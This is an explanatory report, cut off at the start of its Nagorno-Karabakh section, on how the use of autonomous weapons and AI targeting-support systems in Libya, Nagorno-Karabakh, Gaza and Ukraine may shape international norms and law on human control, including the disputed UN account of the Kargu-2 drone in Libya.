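# How the use of military AI in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Gaza and Ukraine shapes international norms

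## Military AI, the four wars and the forums that make the rules

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once required human observation or judgement, such as sorting surveillance images, recommending targets or steering a drone whose radio link has failed. In 2013 states agreed to discuss the most contested form of it, weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, but they still have no treaty. Since then, armies in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Gaza and Ukraine have fought with systems that work this way or come close enough for their status to be disputed. This raises the question of whether military practice becomes the rule when states cannot agree on one.

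A norm is a shared expectation about what conduct is acceptable. It need not be a law, and it can change without a formal agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, warns that states could get used to less human judgement in attacks, weakening the protection of civilians. But use can also lead to a stricter standard. After decades of landmine warfare, injuries to civilians had turned many governments against anti-personnel mines, which led to the 1997 treaty against them. Which way a norm moves depends a good deal on what other states learn about the use and how they respond.

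### Three kinds of system

"Killer robots" and "military AI" are both loose terms, and people apply them to systems that divide the work between person and software quite differently. The differences show in who or what finds, chooses and attacks the target:

- Autonomous weapon system: a person activates it; the system then finds a target, chooses it and attacks it.
- Decision-support system: software finds a possible target and recommends it; a person chooses; soldiers attack with some other weapon.
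- Terminal guidance: a drone operator finds the target and chooses it; software steers the drone over the last stretch and into it.

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which meets in Geneva, agreed to describe such a system as a combination of weapons and technology able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, Aurel Sari calls the description a mixed success. It covers any combination *capable* of doing this, and the parts need only operate together. For example, one sensor might spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere might classify it and a third machine might fire. The parts that play these roles may change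 from one attack to the next, so people may be unable to tell in advance which of them make up the weapon.

Armies mostly use decision-support systems earlier than autonomous weapons in the targeting cycle, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two technologies by their place in this cycle in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target does direct harm, while the risk from decision support is indirect because a person still has to act on the output.

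When a program only recommends targets, the person who approves them is the safeguard, but it can be a weak one. According to *From Ukraine to Gaza* (Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2024), Israel's Lavender program compares the communication patterns of people in Gaza with those of known militants and estimates how likely each person is to belong to an armed group. Another program, Habsora or "the Gospel", identifies buildings that may have a military use. Neither program carries out attacks, but if an officer approves nearly every recommendation after a glance, such a program differs little from an autonomous weapon, even if the officer formally makes the decision.

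*Stop Saying "AI"*, a 2026 article, treats terminal guidance separately from full autonomy. It uses the phrase "last mile targeting" for systems that have only limited autonomy or that lose their connection to an operator. Such guidance is useful because, as Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde point out, onboard software can complete the mission when jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot.

Whether a drone of this sort counts as autonomous depends on what the operator specified. If the operator marks one particular truck, the software only steers the drone to it, but if the operator sends the drone to hit any truck it recognises along a road, the software chooses the target. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of that December, covers the second case by keeping a system in the autonomous category even if a human sets the parameters of the target. The distinction is clear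 enough on paper, but in the field a software update can move the same drone from one category to the other.

Loitering munitions add to the confusion because their name describes how they fly and leaves open who picks the target. A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target, steered by an operator or by its own sensors. Human Rights Watch lists Russia's Lancet, Israel's Harpy and SkyStriker and, "reportedly", the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as examples of autonomous weapons. That grouping is too coarse for tracing norms, because a Harpy homes on radar signals with no operator involved, whereas a Lancet crew ordinarily watches a video feed and picks the target. Some models can work in either mode. Investigators can usually identify the model from wreckage but often cannot tell which mode it used in its last attack.

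### The law that already applies

The ICRC notes that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, covers every means of warfare, including AI. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters. They must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect, and they must take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target. The ICRC stresses in a submission to the UN that the humans who use a system must comply with the law and remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful.

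However, IHL does not state plainly how much a person must do before each strike. Diplomats discuss this as human control, meaning the human judgement that a rule or practice requires over the targets, timing and place of an attack. They dispute the wording. Human Rights Watch asks for "meaningful human control", while the 2025 Geneva draft uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which gives an army far more room to decide what the context requires. The ICRC (2026) says clear, legally binding prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons are urgently needed.

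Practice can shape the rules here because some existing duties are flexible. What counts as a "feasible" precaution, for example, depends on the circumstances at the time. An army that uses AI to attack faster could argue that it had no time to check. Human Rights Watch rejects this argument because a force should not create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. That seems to be the right reading of the law, but an advocacy group cannot settle the question. If governments do not object to short checks in one fast campaign, the argument will be easier to make in the next.

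The law also requires a check before a weapon is used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges its parties to review the legality of any new weapon they develop or acquire. This safeguard is modest, because each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Israel, Türkiye, Azerbaijan and the United States have never joined the Protocol, though the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. A review also depends on good test data, and Human Rights Watch argues that armies are fielding AI faster than anyone can test it, so that the battlefield has become the testing ground. Sari warns that the 2026 description of autonomous weapons, read literally, could force states to review sensors and analytical software that are not weapons, because they may feed a targeting cycle that includes one. It is unclear whether the negotiators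 intended this.

### Where states make the rules

A treaty binds the states that join it. A political commitment is a public promise without legal force, such as the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy or the outcome documents of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Human Rights Watch credits these texts with raising awareness but finds their language of "responsibility" so abstract that it may obscure states' existing duties. When states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required or permitted, it may also become customary international law, which needs no document and can bind states that signed nothing.

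The treaty forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. The convention contains only general provisions, and its five protocols set the bans and restrictions. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, any party may propose another protocol. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in war, so the forum can act before a weapon is used. It is probably too late to do so for autonomous weapons. Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that drones able to strike independently had already appeared in a few conflicts, though not on a wide scale.

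The convention's membership limits what a new protocol could do. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties, including Russia, Ukraine, Israel, the State of Palestine and Türkiye. Libya, Armenia and Azerbaijan are not parties. Parties also choose which protocols to accept. By March 2025, 111 had accepted the protocol on lasers and 99 the protocol on explosive remnants, while only 90 had accepted an amendment that extends the convention's scope to civil wars. A strict protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore not legally bind Libya, Armenia or Azerbaijan unless they joined.

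Talks under the convention began with three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016. The parties then set up the GGE, which first met in 2017 and which non-parties and non-governmental organisations may attend. By 2019 it had adopted eleven guiding principles. What to do with them was another matter. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the options that delegations put forward in 2018:

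- a legally binding instrument
- a political declaration
- further work on how existing law applies
- no new legal measures, on the view that IHL is sufficient

They repeated much the same list in 2019 and the following years. The group's 2023 mandate was to produce "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left the choice open.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes only if no party objects. In November 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument, but the conference that month agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The consensus rule also means that the wording of any text that passes has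 to be acceptable to the states that make and use the weapons.

In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto, so a government that could block a text in Geneva can only vote against it in New York. Draft resolutions on weapons go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. These resolutions are recommendations and are not legally binding, but they put each government's position on record and can start a process. For instance, the Assembly convened the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, although the nuclear-armed states did not take part.

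The two forums also cover different systems. The GGE's mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so on the usual reading it excludes software that recommends targets to an officer. The Assembly took up the broader subject of AI in the military domain in resolution 80/58, which led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. States have therefore discussed decision-support systems but have not negotiated a treaty on them.

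### The four wars compared

The label "AI war" does little to distinguish the cases. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde note that the Israeli army claimed the "first AI war" for an operation in Gaza in 2021, and that *Time* magazine applied the same label to Ukraine in 2024. It is more useful to ask which system is at issue and how much outsiders can establish about it. Evidence that an army used a system is often much stronger than evidence of what the system did without human involvement, so the last column of the table separates the two where they differ.

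| War | Dates | Parties | Main system at issue | Kind | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | April 2019 to October 2020 | Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, against Khalifa Haftar's forces | Kargu-2 loitering munition | Possibly an autonomous weapon | Fair on presence; weak on any attack without an operator |
| Nagorno-Karabakh | September to November 2020 | Azerbaijan against Armenia and Karabakh Armenian forces | Harop loitering munition | Operator-guided, with a radar-homing mode | Strong on use; weak on the mode of individual attacks |
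| Gaza | From October 2023 | Israel against Hamas and other Palestinian armed groups | Lavender and the Gospel | Decision support | Moderate: officers' testimony to journalists and outside research, few official records |
| Ukraine | From February 2022 (full-scale invasion) | Russia against Ukraine | Drones with software that holds a target | Terminal guidance | Strong on use; weak on how often software chooses the target |

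### Routes from use to norm

To show that a war changed a rule, there must be evidence in each case that somebody cited a weapon's use in that war, or bought the weapon, rewrote a manual or changed a vote because of that use. It is not enough that a rule was loosened some years after a new weapon appeared, because armies were investing in AI before any of these conflicts. For example, the American targeting program Maven dates from 2017, so its reported use against Iran in 2026 does not by itself show that the United States copied Israel.

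Of the possible links between wartime use and international norms, precedent is the most closely tied to law. One state uses a system, others object or keep quiet, and later users cite the episode as evidence of what the law permits. Sales are another possible link. Makers call a weapon "combat-proven" to claim that it has worked in war, and Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde found "Tested in Ukraine" used as a selling point at the Eurosatory arms fair in June 2024. A buyer who acquires a drone may also acquire the maker's assumptions about the operator's role. Armies can also imitate what they see without buying anything, by changing their training, doctrine and procurement plans. Wartime use may affect diplomatic positions too, because a government that depends on a system in war has a reason to vote against limits on it, as does the government that supplies it. In Geneva, negotiators can write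 the definitions and exceptions in a treaty text so that the weapons their armies already field remain lawful.

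## How conduct in war becomes a norm or a law

The way armies fight can change the rules only if other states come to regard their conduct as permitted, normal or intolerable. Scholars explain how this happens in three main ways. International lawyers ask whether the conduct has become customary law. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, political scientists who study autonomous weapons, look at routines inside armed forces, where engineers and officers may establish what is normal long before diplomats discuss it. Older research in international relations studies how campaigners and governments persuade most states to accept a rule. These explanations lead to different expectations about the same war, and the history of earlier weapons suggests when each one holds.

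### Custom: conduct plus a claim of right

The International Law Commission, made up of 34 lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the standard method for identifying customary law in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). A lawyer has to establish separately that a practice is general and that states accept it as law, which is called *opinio juris*. Without that acceptance, even a common practice is only a usage that states may drop when they like. A belief about the law also remains an aspiration if no state acts on it.

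The Commission counts as practice both battlefield conduct, such as the "deployment of certain weapons", and diplomatic protests, court decisions and positions on UN resolutions. The conduct of companies and non-state armed groups does not count, although a government's reaction to it can. The practice must be widespread, representative of the regions and interests at stake, and close to uniform. The Commission sets no minimum period but rejects the idea of "instant custom".

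Acceptance as law is harder to establish than practice. A state must act in the belief that the law obliges or entitles it to do so, not merely because the act is convenient. For example, a drone unit may leave the last stretch of an attack to software because jamming has cut its radio link. That is a military reason, and a lawyer can infer nothing about the law from it until a government claims that such attacks are lawful. If enough states make the claim and few object, this creates a rule that binds every state except those that objected persistently while it was forming.

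No rule specifically bans autonomous weapons, so an army that fields them does not have to prove a customary right to do so. Wartime practice is more likely to matter by keeping a customary ban from forming, or by influencing how states interpret their existing open-ended duties. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of later practice if it shows that the parties agree on what a treaty means. If the parties to Additional Protocol I came to treat a check of a few seconds as a "feasible" precaution, their agreement would be a strong argument that it is one.

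Under the United Nations text, a state's failure to react to a practice can be evidence of acceptance only if the circumstances called for a reaction and the state was able to react, meaning that it knew of the practice and had time to respond. Silence may be stronger evidence when the practice directly harms the silent state. These conditions are hard to meet in the four wars. Armenia had good reason to protest about the loitering munitions that hit its forces, but it would often have struggled to establish whether an operator or a sensor had chosen the target. A government on another continent probably knew even less and had less reason to comment.

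Uncertainty of this kind can last for decades. Before September 2001, most governments, including the US government, publicly condemned targeted killing. In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) finds that only a handful of states now carry it out regularly, while many others have stayed conspicuously silent about it. Some lawyers take this silence as consent, while others say it proves nothing. Bode thinks it adds to the uncertainty. That seems right under the Commission's test, since most of the silent states had no drone strikes on their own territory.

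Secret conduct does not count towards customary law until other states learn of it. A classified targeting program therefore carries no weight as a precedent, but a leak can change that quickly. Once credible press reports describe the program, other governments can react, and their silence may begin to count as acceptance.

States tend to protect a rule when they deny breaking it. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule if it appears to break it but defends itself by invoking an exception within the rule. By similar logic, a government that insists an operator approved every strike lends some support to the expectation that an operator should do so, even if the claim is false. The support is limited because human control is not yet an established customary rule in its own right.

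States also dispute whose practice matters most. Lawyers must consider whether "specially affected" states, those most involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule, take part in the practice. In a 2006 letter about the ICRC's study of customary humanitarian law, US government lawyers argued that this status belongs to states with a distinctive history of taking part in armed conflict. On that view, the United States, Russia and Israel would have an outsized say over autonomous weapons. The Commission, however, states that the term does not refer to a state's relative power, and its example for rules on foreign investment includes states that receive the money as well as those that export it. By analogy, states struck by drones are as specially affected as the states that launch them. Under this reading, which is the better one, protests from Libya or Armenia would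 make a permissive customary rule difficult to establish, though they would not amount to a veto.

Customary law is a poor way to detect changes in norms early. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) judged that even the long American record of drone strikes fell far short of a customary rule, because state practice was too sparse and *opinio juris* was lacking. Even fewer states had anything close to an autonomous weapon. Yet the strikes had already made it harder to challenge the further spread and use of drones.

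### Routine: how "appropriate" control shrinks

Bode and Huelss deal with this gap by widening the idea of a norm. They use "fundamental norms" for norms about what is right, such as respect for human rights. Procedural norms concern what works inside an organisation, such as speed, obedience to orders or defeating the enemy. Researchers usually assume that procedures put fundamental norms into effect, but Bode and Huelss argue that procedures can also shape those norms. If a force adopts a procedure because it is fast and repeats it until it is standard, the procedure can come to define what a phrase like "human control" means without a vote or a legal opinion.

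Air defence is the best-documented case. Bode (2025) writes in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that military planners in the 1960s feared crews could not react in time to low-flying anti-ship missiles, so engineers designed systems to do more and more of the work. In the French-made Crotale, for example, software makes all the decisions in detecting and tracking a target, though the operator has a limited time to override its choice of sensor.

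*Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode, 2023) treats training as a source of norms, alongside design and operation. Crews that train on an air defence system learn to supervise it, which mostly means watching, waiting and then authorising or stopping an engagement within seconds. Repeated use makes this arrangement normal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that some 89 states operate air defence systems of some type. By the time diplomats took up human control in the 2010s, decades of using such systems had already given the phrase a modest meaning. Bode found that participants in the GGE ignored this history, distanced themselves from it or cited it approvingly, but did not scrutinise it.

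Bode links the difficulties of supervising such systems to the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. Operators may have almost nothing to do for hours and then far too much, and they may understand little about how the system reached its output. In *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode told Ruigrok (2026) that operators sometimes have as little as ten seconds to decide.

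Bode sees the same drift in newer systems. The anti-personnel loitering munitions in one sample could stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and had ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, so the person who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit, or where. Officers who use decision-support software work from information that the software has already sorted. The 2025 note concludes that states now appear to accept a reduced form of control as "appropriate", and that nobody set out to produce this result.

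This argument is convincing for air defence but less so beyond it. A ship's crew that lets software engage an incoming missile has only seconds to respond, and the target is almost certainly a weapon. States that accept little human control in that case have not thereby accepted it when the targets are a list of people in a city. A repeated practice may also be only a habit. To show that a norm exists, a researcher needs evidence that officers or governments regard the reduced human role as acceptable, such as their defending it when challenged or treating a slower check as a fault. Bode acknowledges that not every practice creates a norm and that what becomes of contested practices is an open, empirical question.

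Such evidence is hard to get. Bode's team relies on company brochures, press releases, informal talks with officials and reports on accidents, and it cannot observe exercises in Russia or China. Not all of the available evidence points towards less human control. Bode and Huelss themselves mention several cancelled programmes and a cultural reluctance in the US military to hand attack decisions to software.

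Routines can also raise the standard. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025) presents a project in which 47 experts helped collect working methods that strengthen the operator's role, such as interfaces that show when a system is not working as planned. By June 2026, the negotiators seemed to have noticed the problem too. Bode (2026), in *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, told a UN meeting that parts of the Geneva draft appear designed to stop human control from becoming "nominal", meaning that a person seems to decide but lacks the time, information or mental capacity to do so. This contrasts with the neglect Bode described three years earlier, although a draft does not itself change how crews work.

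### Argument: how harm becomes a prohibition

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described the life cycle of a norm in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). In the first stage, "norm entrepreneurs" who are convinced that something is wrong work through an organisation, often a campaign group or a UN body, to frame the problem and win over governments. The tipping point usually comes when about a third of all states have accepted the norm. In the second stage, a cascade, other governments join quickly because they care about their standing among their peers. In the last stage, officials and soldiers follow the rule without debating it.

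Whether a norm becomes established depends on which states support it, as well as how many. Some states are "critical" because the norm would fail to achieve its purpose without them. Finnemore and Sikkink used landmines as an example. About 60 states backed a ban by May 1997, but support from Britain and France that year probably mattered more than support from countries that had never made mines.

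For weapons, wartime harm usually supplies the material for the first stage, such as casualty figures, photographs and survivors who can address a conference, but it does not guarantee the second stage. In November 2017, according to Bode and Huelss, 22 states wanted a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, and none of them was a major developer. By Stop Killer Robots' count, 98 states now favour a binding instrument, which is a less specific demand. They make up about half the UN's membership, well past a third, but too few of them are critical states, and the leading military powers have not rushed to join.

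Bode and Huelss object that studies of this type start with public debate and overlook how soldiers came to see certain uses of a weapon as appropriate before anyone contested those uses. The criticism is fair, and the practice explanation accounts well for how a weapon becomes normal. But it doesn't explain well how a normal weapon becomes unacceptable, as anti-personnel mines did.

### Submarines, lasers and mines

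In the London Protocol of 1936, the main naval powers agreed that submarines had to follow the same rules as surface ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first bringing its crew and passengers to safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Germany accepted the rule the same year. But during the Second World War, German, British and American submarines all sank merchant ships without warning, at least in some waters.

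The Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German U-boats, partly on this charge. In 1946 it found that sinking neutral merchant ships without warning in declared zones had violated the protocol. It did not find him guilty over British merchant ships, which Britain had armed and drawn into its system for reporting submarines. The judges sentenced Dönitz to ten years on other grounds. They declined to base the sentence on any breach of submarine law, citing a British order to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak and Admiral Nimitz's statement that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from the first day.

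Bode and Huelss (2017), following the security scholar Herbert Lin, cite this campaign as a case in which practice undermined agreed norms. That is correct for the war at sea, but the legal result was more mixed. The judges still treated the sinkings of neutral ships as breaches, and governments had mostly defended their campaigns as responses to the enemy's conduct, without claiming a new general right. But because both sides had waged such campaigns, the willingness to punish them disappeared, and merchant ships that help a war effort lost much of their protection. The same could happen between Russia and Ukraine, since both armies depend on similar drones and have little reason to accuse each other.

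Campaigners against blinding lasers had no war casualties to point to, so they and the ICRC argued from the injuries these weapons would cause. In 1995 the United States had such a weapon close to production and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. That October, the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The protocol banned weapons that few forces relied on and allowed the laser rangefinders and target markers that armies already used, even though these can damage eyes by accident.

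In 2016, China cited the laser protocol as a model for a protocol on autonomous weapons. The comparison has since weakened. A blinding laser can be recognised by its purpose, but a drone's autonomous mode may be one of several settings, and armies now have an interest in keeping it. Bode told Ruigrok that China's own proposal turned out to exclude much of what armies already do.

Restrictions on mines took much longer to develop. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* dates the wide use of mines from the Second World War and the first public debate from the 1970s. The CCW's protocol on mines, which states adopted in 1980 and tightened in 1996, restricted the weapon but did not ban it. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW's consensus rule, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in December 1997. By then the campaign and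 the forum had changed, and so had the military's opinion of the weapon, since a 1996 study for the ICRC by serving and retired officers had concluded that mines were of limited use.

The war in Ukraine has since led five states to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal, citing a greater threat from Russia and Belarus. Russia never joined the treaty and has mined large parts of Ukraine. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. The treaty does not let a state at war complete its withdrawal before the fighting ends, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for.

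The five governments gave six months' notice before leaving the mine ban, as states do when they think a rule binds them. None claimed that Russian use had made mines lawful. But the humanitarian ban still lost five members, because they feared an enemy that had not joined it and had come to see mines as useful again. Both conditions could easily arise with armed drones that choose their own targets, so a treaty against those drones would face the same pressure.

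### Signs of legitimation and signs of restriction

The reactions of governments and armed forces to a weapon's use are better evidence of how a norm is changing than how often the weapon is used, provided that those reactions refer to the war in question. Frequency of use does not show the direction of change, because heavy use came before both the loss of protection for merchant shipping and the ban on mines.

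| Where to look | Use legitimises | Use provokes restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The user's explanation | The government says the law allows software to choose the target | The government denies that software chose, or calls the attack an error |
| States that know the facts | Those with reason to object stay silent | They protest in legal terms and others join them |
| Manuals and training | Forces cite the war when they shorten or drop human checks | Forces cite the war when they add checks or time for them |
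| States that make the weapon | They seek exceptions for systems already in service | At least one major producer accepts a limit on a system it uses |
| After harm to civilians | The system stays in service unchanged | Commanders suspend or modify it, or someone faces punishment |

A single war can provide evidence about both the law and military routine, even when the two conflict. Governments may keep promising human control in Geneva, which is evidence about the law, while their crews exercise less of it, which is evidence about routine. The rule on submarines likewise stayed in force while captains ignored it. Silence about an attack is not evidence about either if no outside government could tell whether a person or a program had picked the target.

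## Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh: early cases and disputed evidence

Forces in both Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh fought with Turkish-made drones in 2020, and both wars are now standard examples in arguments about autonomous weapons. The evidence from Libya consists of two paragraphs in a UN report on sanctions. Photographs and videos from Nagorno-Karabakh show hundreds of wrecked vehicles, but remotely piloted aircraft carried out most of the drone attacks they record.

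### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter with a warhead, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using a camera and image-recognition software. It became famous through the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a 548-page document largely about arms shipments, fuel smuggling and armed groups.

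The two paragraphs describe how Khalifa Haftar's siege of Tripoli ended. The Government of National Accord (GNA) already had Bayraktar TB2s, Turkish remotely piloted aircraft that fire guided munitions, but Haftar's side easily shot them down with Pantsir S-1 air defence vehicles. Türkiye then sent warships, air defence missiles, jamming equipment and military advisers, and on 27 March 2020 the GNA announced an offensive. The panel wrote that Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged", either by unmanned combat aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

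This passage establishes rather little. Because of the "or", its first sentence would be true even if remotely piloted aircraft had made every attack. The panel also classed loitering munitions in general as lethal autonomous weapons. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) surveyed 24 models and found that makers advertise most loitering munitions as needing an operator to authorise the strike. The panel may therefore only have been using the term loosely.

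The second sentence is stronger, but a drone without a data link might be flying to coordinates that someone entered before launch, following a vehicle that an operator had marked, or searching for a target on its own. The word "find" suggests that the panel meant the last, but the panel gave no technical details. It described how the weapons were programmed but no specific attack, and the passage doesn't include a place, unit or number of drones.

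The panel also did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The phrase "significant casualties" appears in the next paragraph of its report, but it refers to the Pantsir vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drone warfare, took it to imply that people had died, according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. That is a reasonable guess, since a Pantsir has a crew. But TB2s had destroyed many Pantsirs in Syria and Libya, as The War Zone's *Everything we know about the fighting that has erupted* noted, so there is no particular reason to attribute these losses to the Kargu-2. Even James Vincent's sceptical article in The Verge, reprinted as teaching material in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, wrongly applied the phrase to Haftar's retreating troops.

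The panel cited no source specifically for the claim about programming. A footnote to this part of the report lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary, without matching them to individual statements. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic. The panel travelled to Libya in late November 2020, about six months after the fighting around Tripoli ended.

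None of this mattered much for the panel's purposes. The panel had to show that states were breaking the arms embargo, and wreckage is good evidence that a weapon has arrived. Its table of violations names Türkiye as responsible for the Kargu-2, identified on 27 May 2020, and lists an Israeli-made Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020, without naming a responsible state. The case for calling the radar-homing Harpy an autonomous weapon is much stronger than the case for the Kargu-2, but the Kargu-2 made the news, presumably because image recognition can be used to target people.

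### Headlines and denials

When the report came out in March 2021, European Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts criticise effectiveness of Libya arms embargo & sanctions* (2021) led with the panel's finding that the embargo was "totally ineffective". The report's passage on autonomous drones became news about two months later, through Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling. Kallenborn's claim in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted by Connecticut Public (2021), was conditional: if "anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case.

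Some 2021 accounts understated the uncertainty about whether a drone had attacked people autonomously in Libya. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers there, and added "if confirmed" only in the next sentence. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) dated the probable use to March 2020, although the UN panel had said only that the attacks came after the offensive that began on 27 March. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) said the UN had found that the Kargu-2 contributed to the casualties, but also quoted Kallenborn as saying, "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people".

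The campaign group Stop Killer Robots went further in *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, which announced that the UN had revealed the use of autonomous weapons. It quoted the panel's sentence but replaced the words about unmanned combat aircraft with an ellipsis, so the shortened version described autonomous weapons alone hunting down the fighters.

The Turkish side denied the story. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that the drone attacks only when an operator presses a button, according to The EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, who then headed the government's defence procurement agency, said that the Turkish Armed Forces had an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Demir's statement does not fully answer the panel, which had described a campaign by GNA-affiliated forces with Turkish advisers, because a Libyan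 unit using a Turkish drone may not have followed the Turkish military's procedure.

STM's denial was also hard to reconcile with its own advertising, which had promoted the Kargu-2 as using onboard machine-learning algorithms to respond to targets such as a vehicle or a person. In a 2025 STM release, Güleryüz called a new version that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous". That version has a different sensor and STM tested it against small drones, so the release is not evidence of what happened in Libya. It does suggest that a company can advertise autonomy to buyers while denying it when responding to a possible breach of the laws of war. STM now says the Kargu operates in 15 countries.

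### Why wreckage and footage cannot show the mode

Investigators who reached a crash site in Libya on the same day could hardly have learned whether the drone had selected its target autonomously, because autonomous mode is a software setting. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 that attacks autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". The weapon also destroys itself when it works, so it leaves little evidence beyond the damage. Kallenborn raised this problem in TAG24's *Fire, forget, and find*.

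Even an intact drone might not show whether it had chosen its own target. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an analysis by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that a weapon's internal parts will not always reveal what it can do. Finding target-recognition software in the drone's memory would prove only that it *could* have chosen a target. Watts and Bode (2023) document such functions in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* but cannot tell whether armies have switched them on, which depends partly on each force's rules of engagement.

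Film shot from the ground doesn't show whether a drone is attacking autonomously or under an operator's control, because the dive looks the same in both modes. Film from the drone's own camera shows that a video link existed at some point, but the person at the other end may have been choosing the target or just watching. An intercepted radio signal that cuts out before impact is also inconclusive, since the cause could be jamming, or terminal guidance towards a target that an operator had already marked.

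The best evidence would be the mission log, the software settings, the orders given to the crew and the crew's testimony. The force that carried out the attack holds all of these and has little reason to hand them over. In Libya, as Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out at the time, the GNA's side was also firing howitzers and long-range rockets, which made it hard to attribute a given casualty to any one weapon.

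UNIDIR concluded that it was impossible to say whether the Libyan strike counted as autonomous warfare. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon would cover the Kargu-2 if it could tell many kinds of target apart and carry out every step of an attack. If it only locked onto an object and followed it, it was closer to a heat-seeking missile. UNIDIR guessed that the drone fell somewhere between the two, and noted that programming it for its mission was a form of human control. It still thought the case worth studying, because someone had apparently fielded image-recognition software that was likely to fail constantly in such surroundings. This worry is serious only if software was choosing at least some of the targets, because an operator watching the video could catch many mistakes.

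Kargu-2s were in Libya, and forces on the GNA's side probably used them, but no outsider has shown that one ever chose its own target. The Geneva experts' 2026 description of autonomous weapons partly avoids this problem, because it is based on what a system can do. But STM's brochure and STM's denial conflict, so even the drone's abilities in 2020 remain open to dispute.

### Azerbaijan's drones and their operators

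The war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s, began on 27 September 2020 and lasted 44 days. Azerbaijan had a new armed drone, the TB2, whose crew watches the video from a ground station, selects a target and fires. It also had several Israeli loitering munitions, including the Harop, the SkyStriker and the Orbiter 1K, while Armenia had no armed drones. The Harop's first reported use in combat was in the region's brief war of April 2016, according to the Topchubashov Center's *Game of drones in the South Caucasus*.

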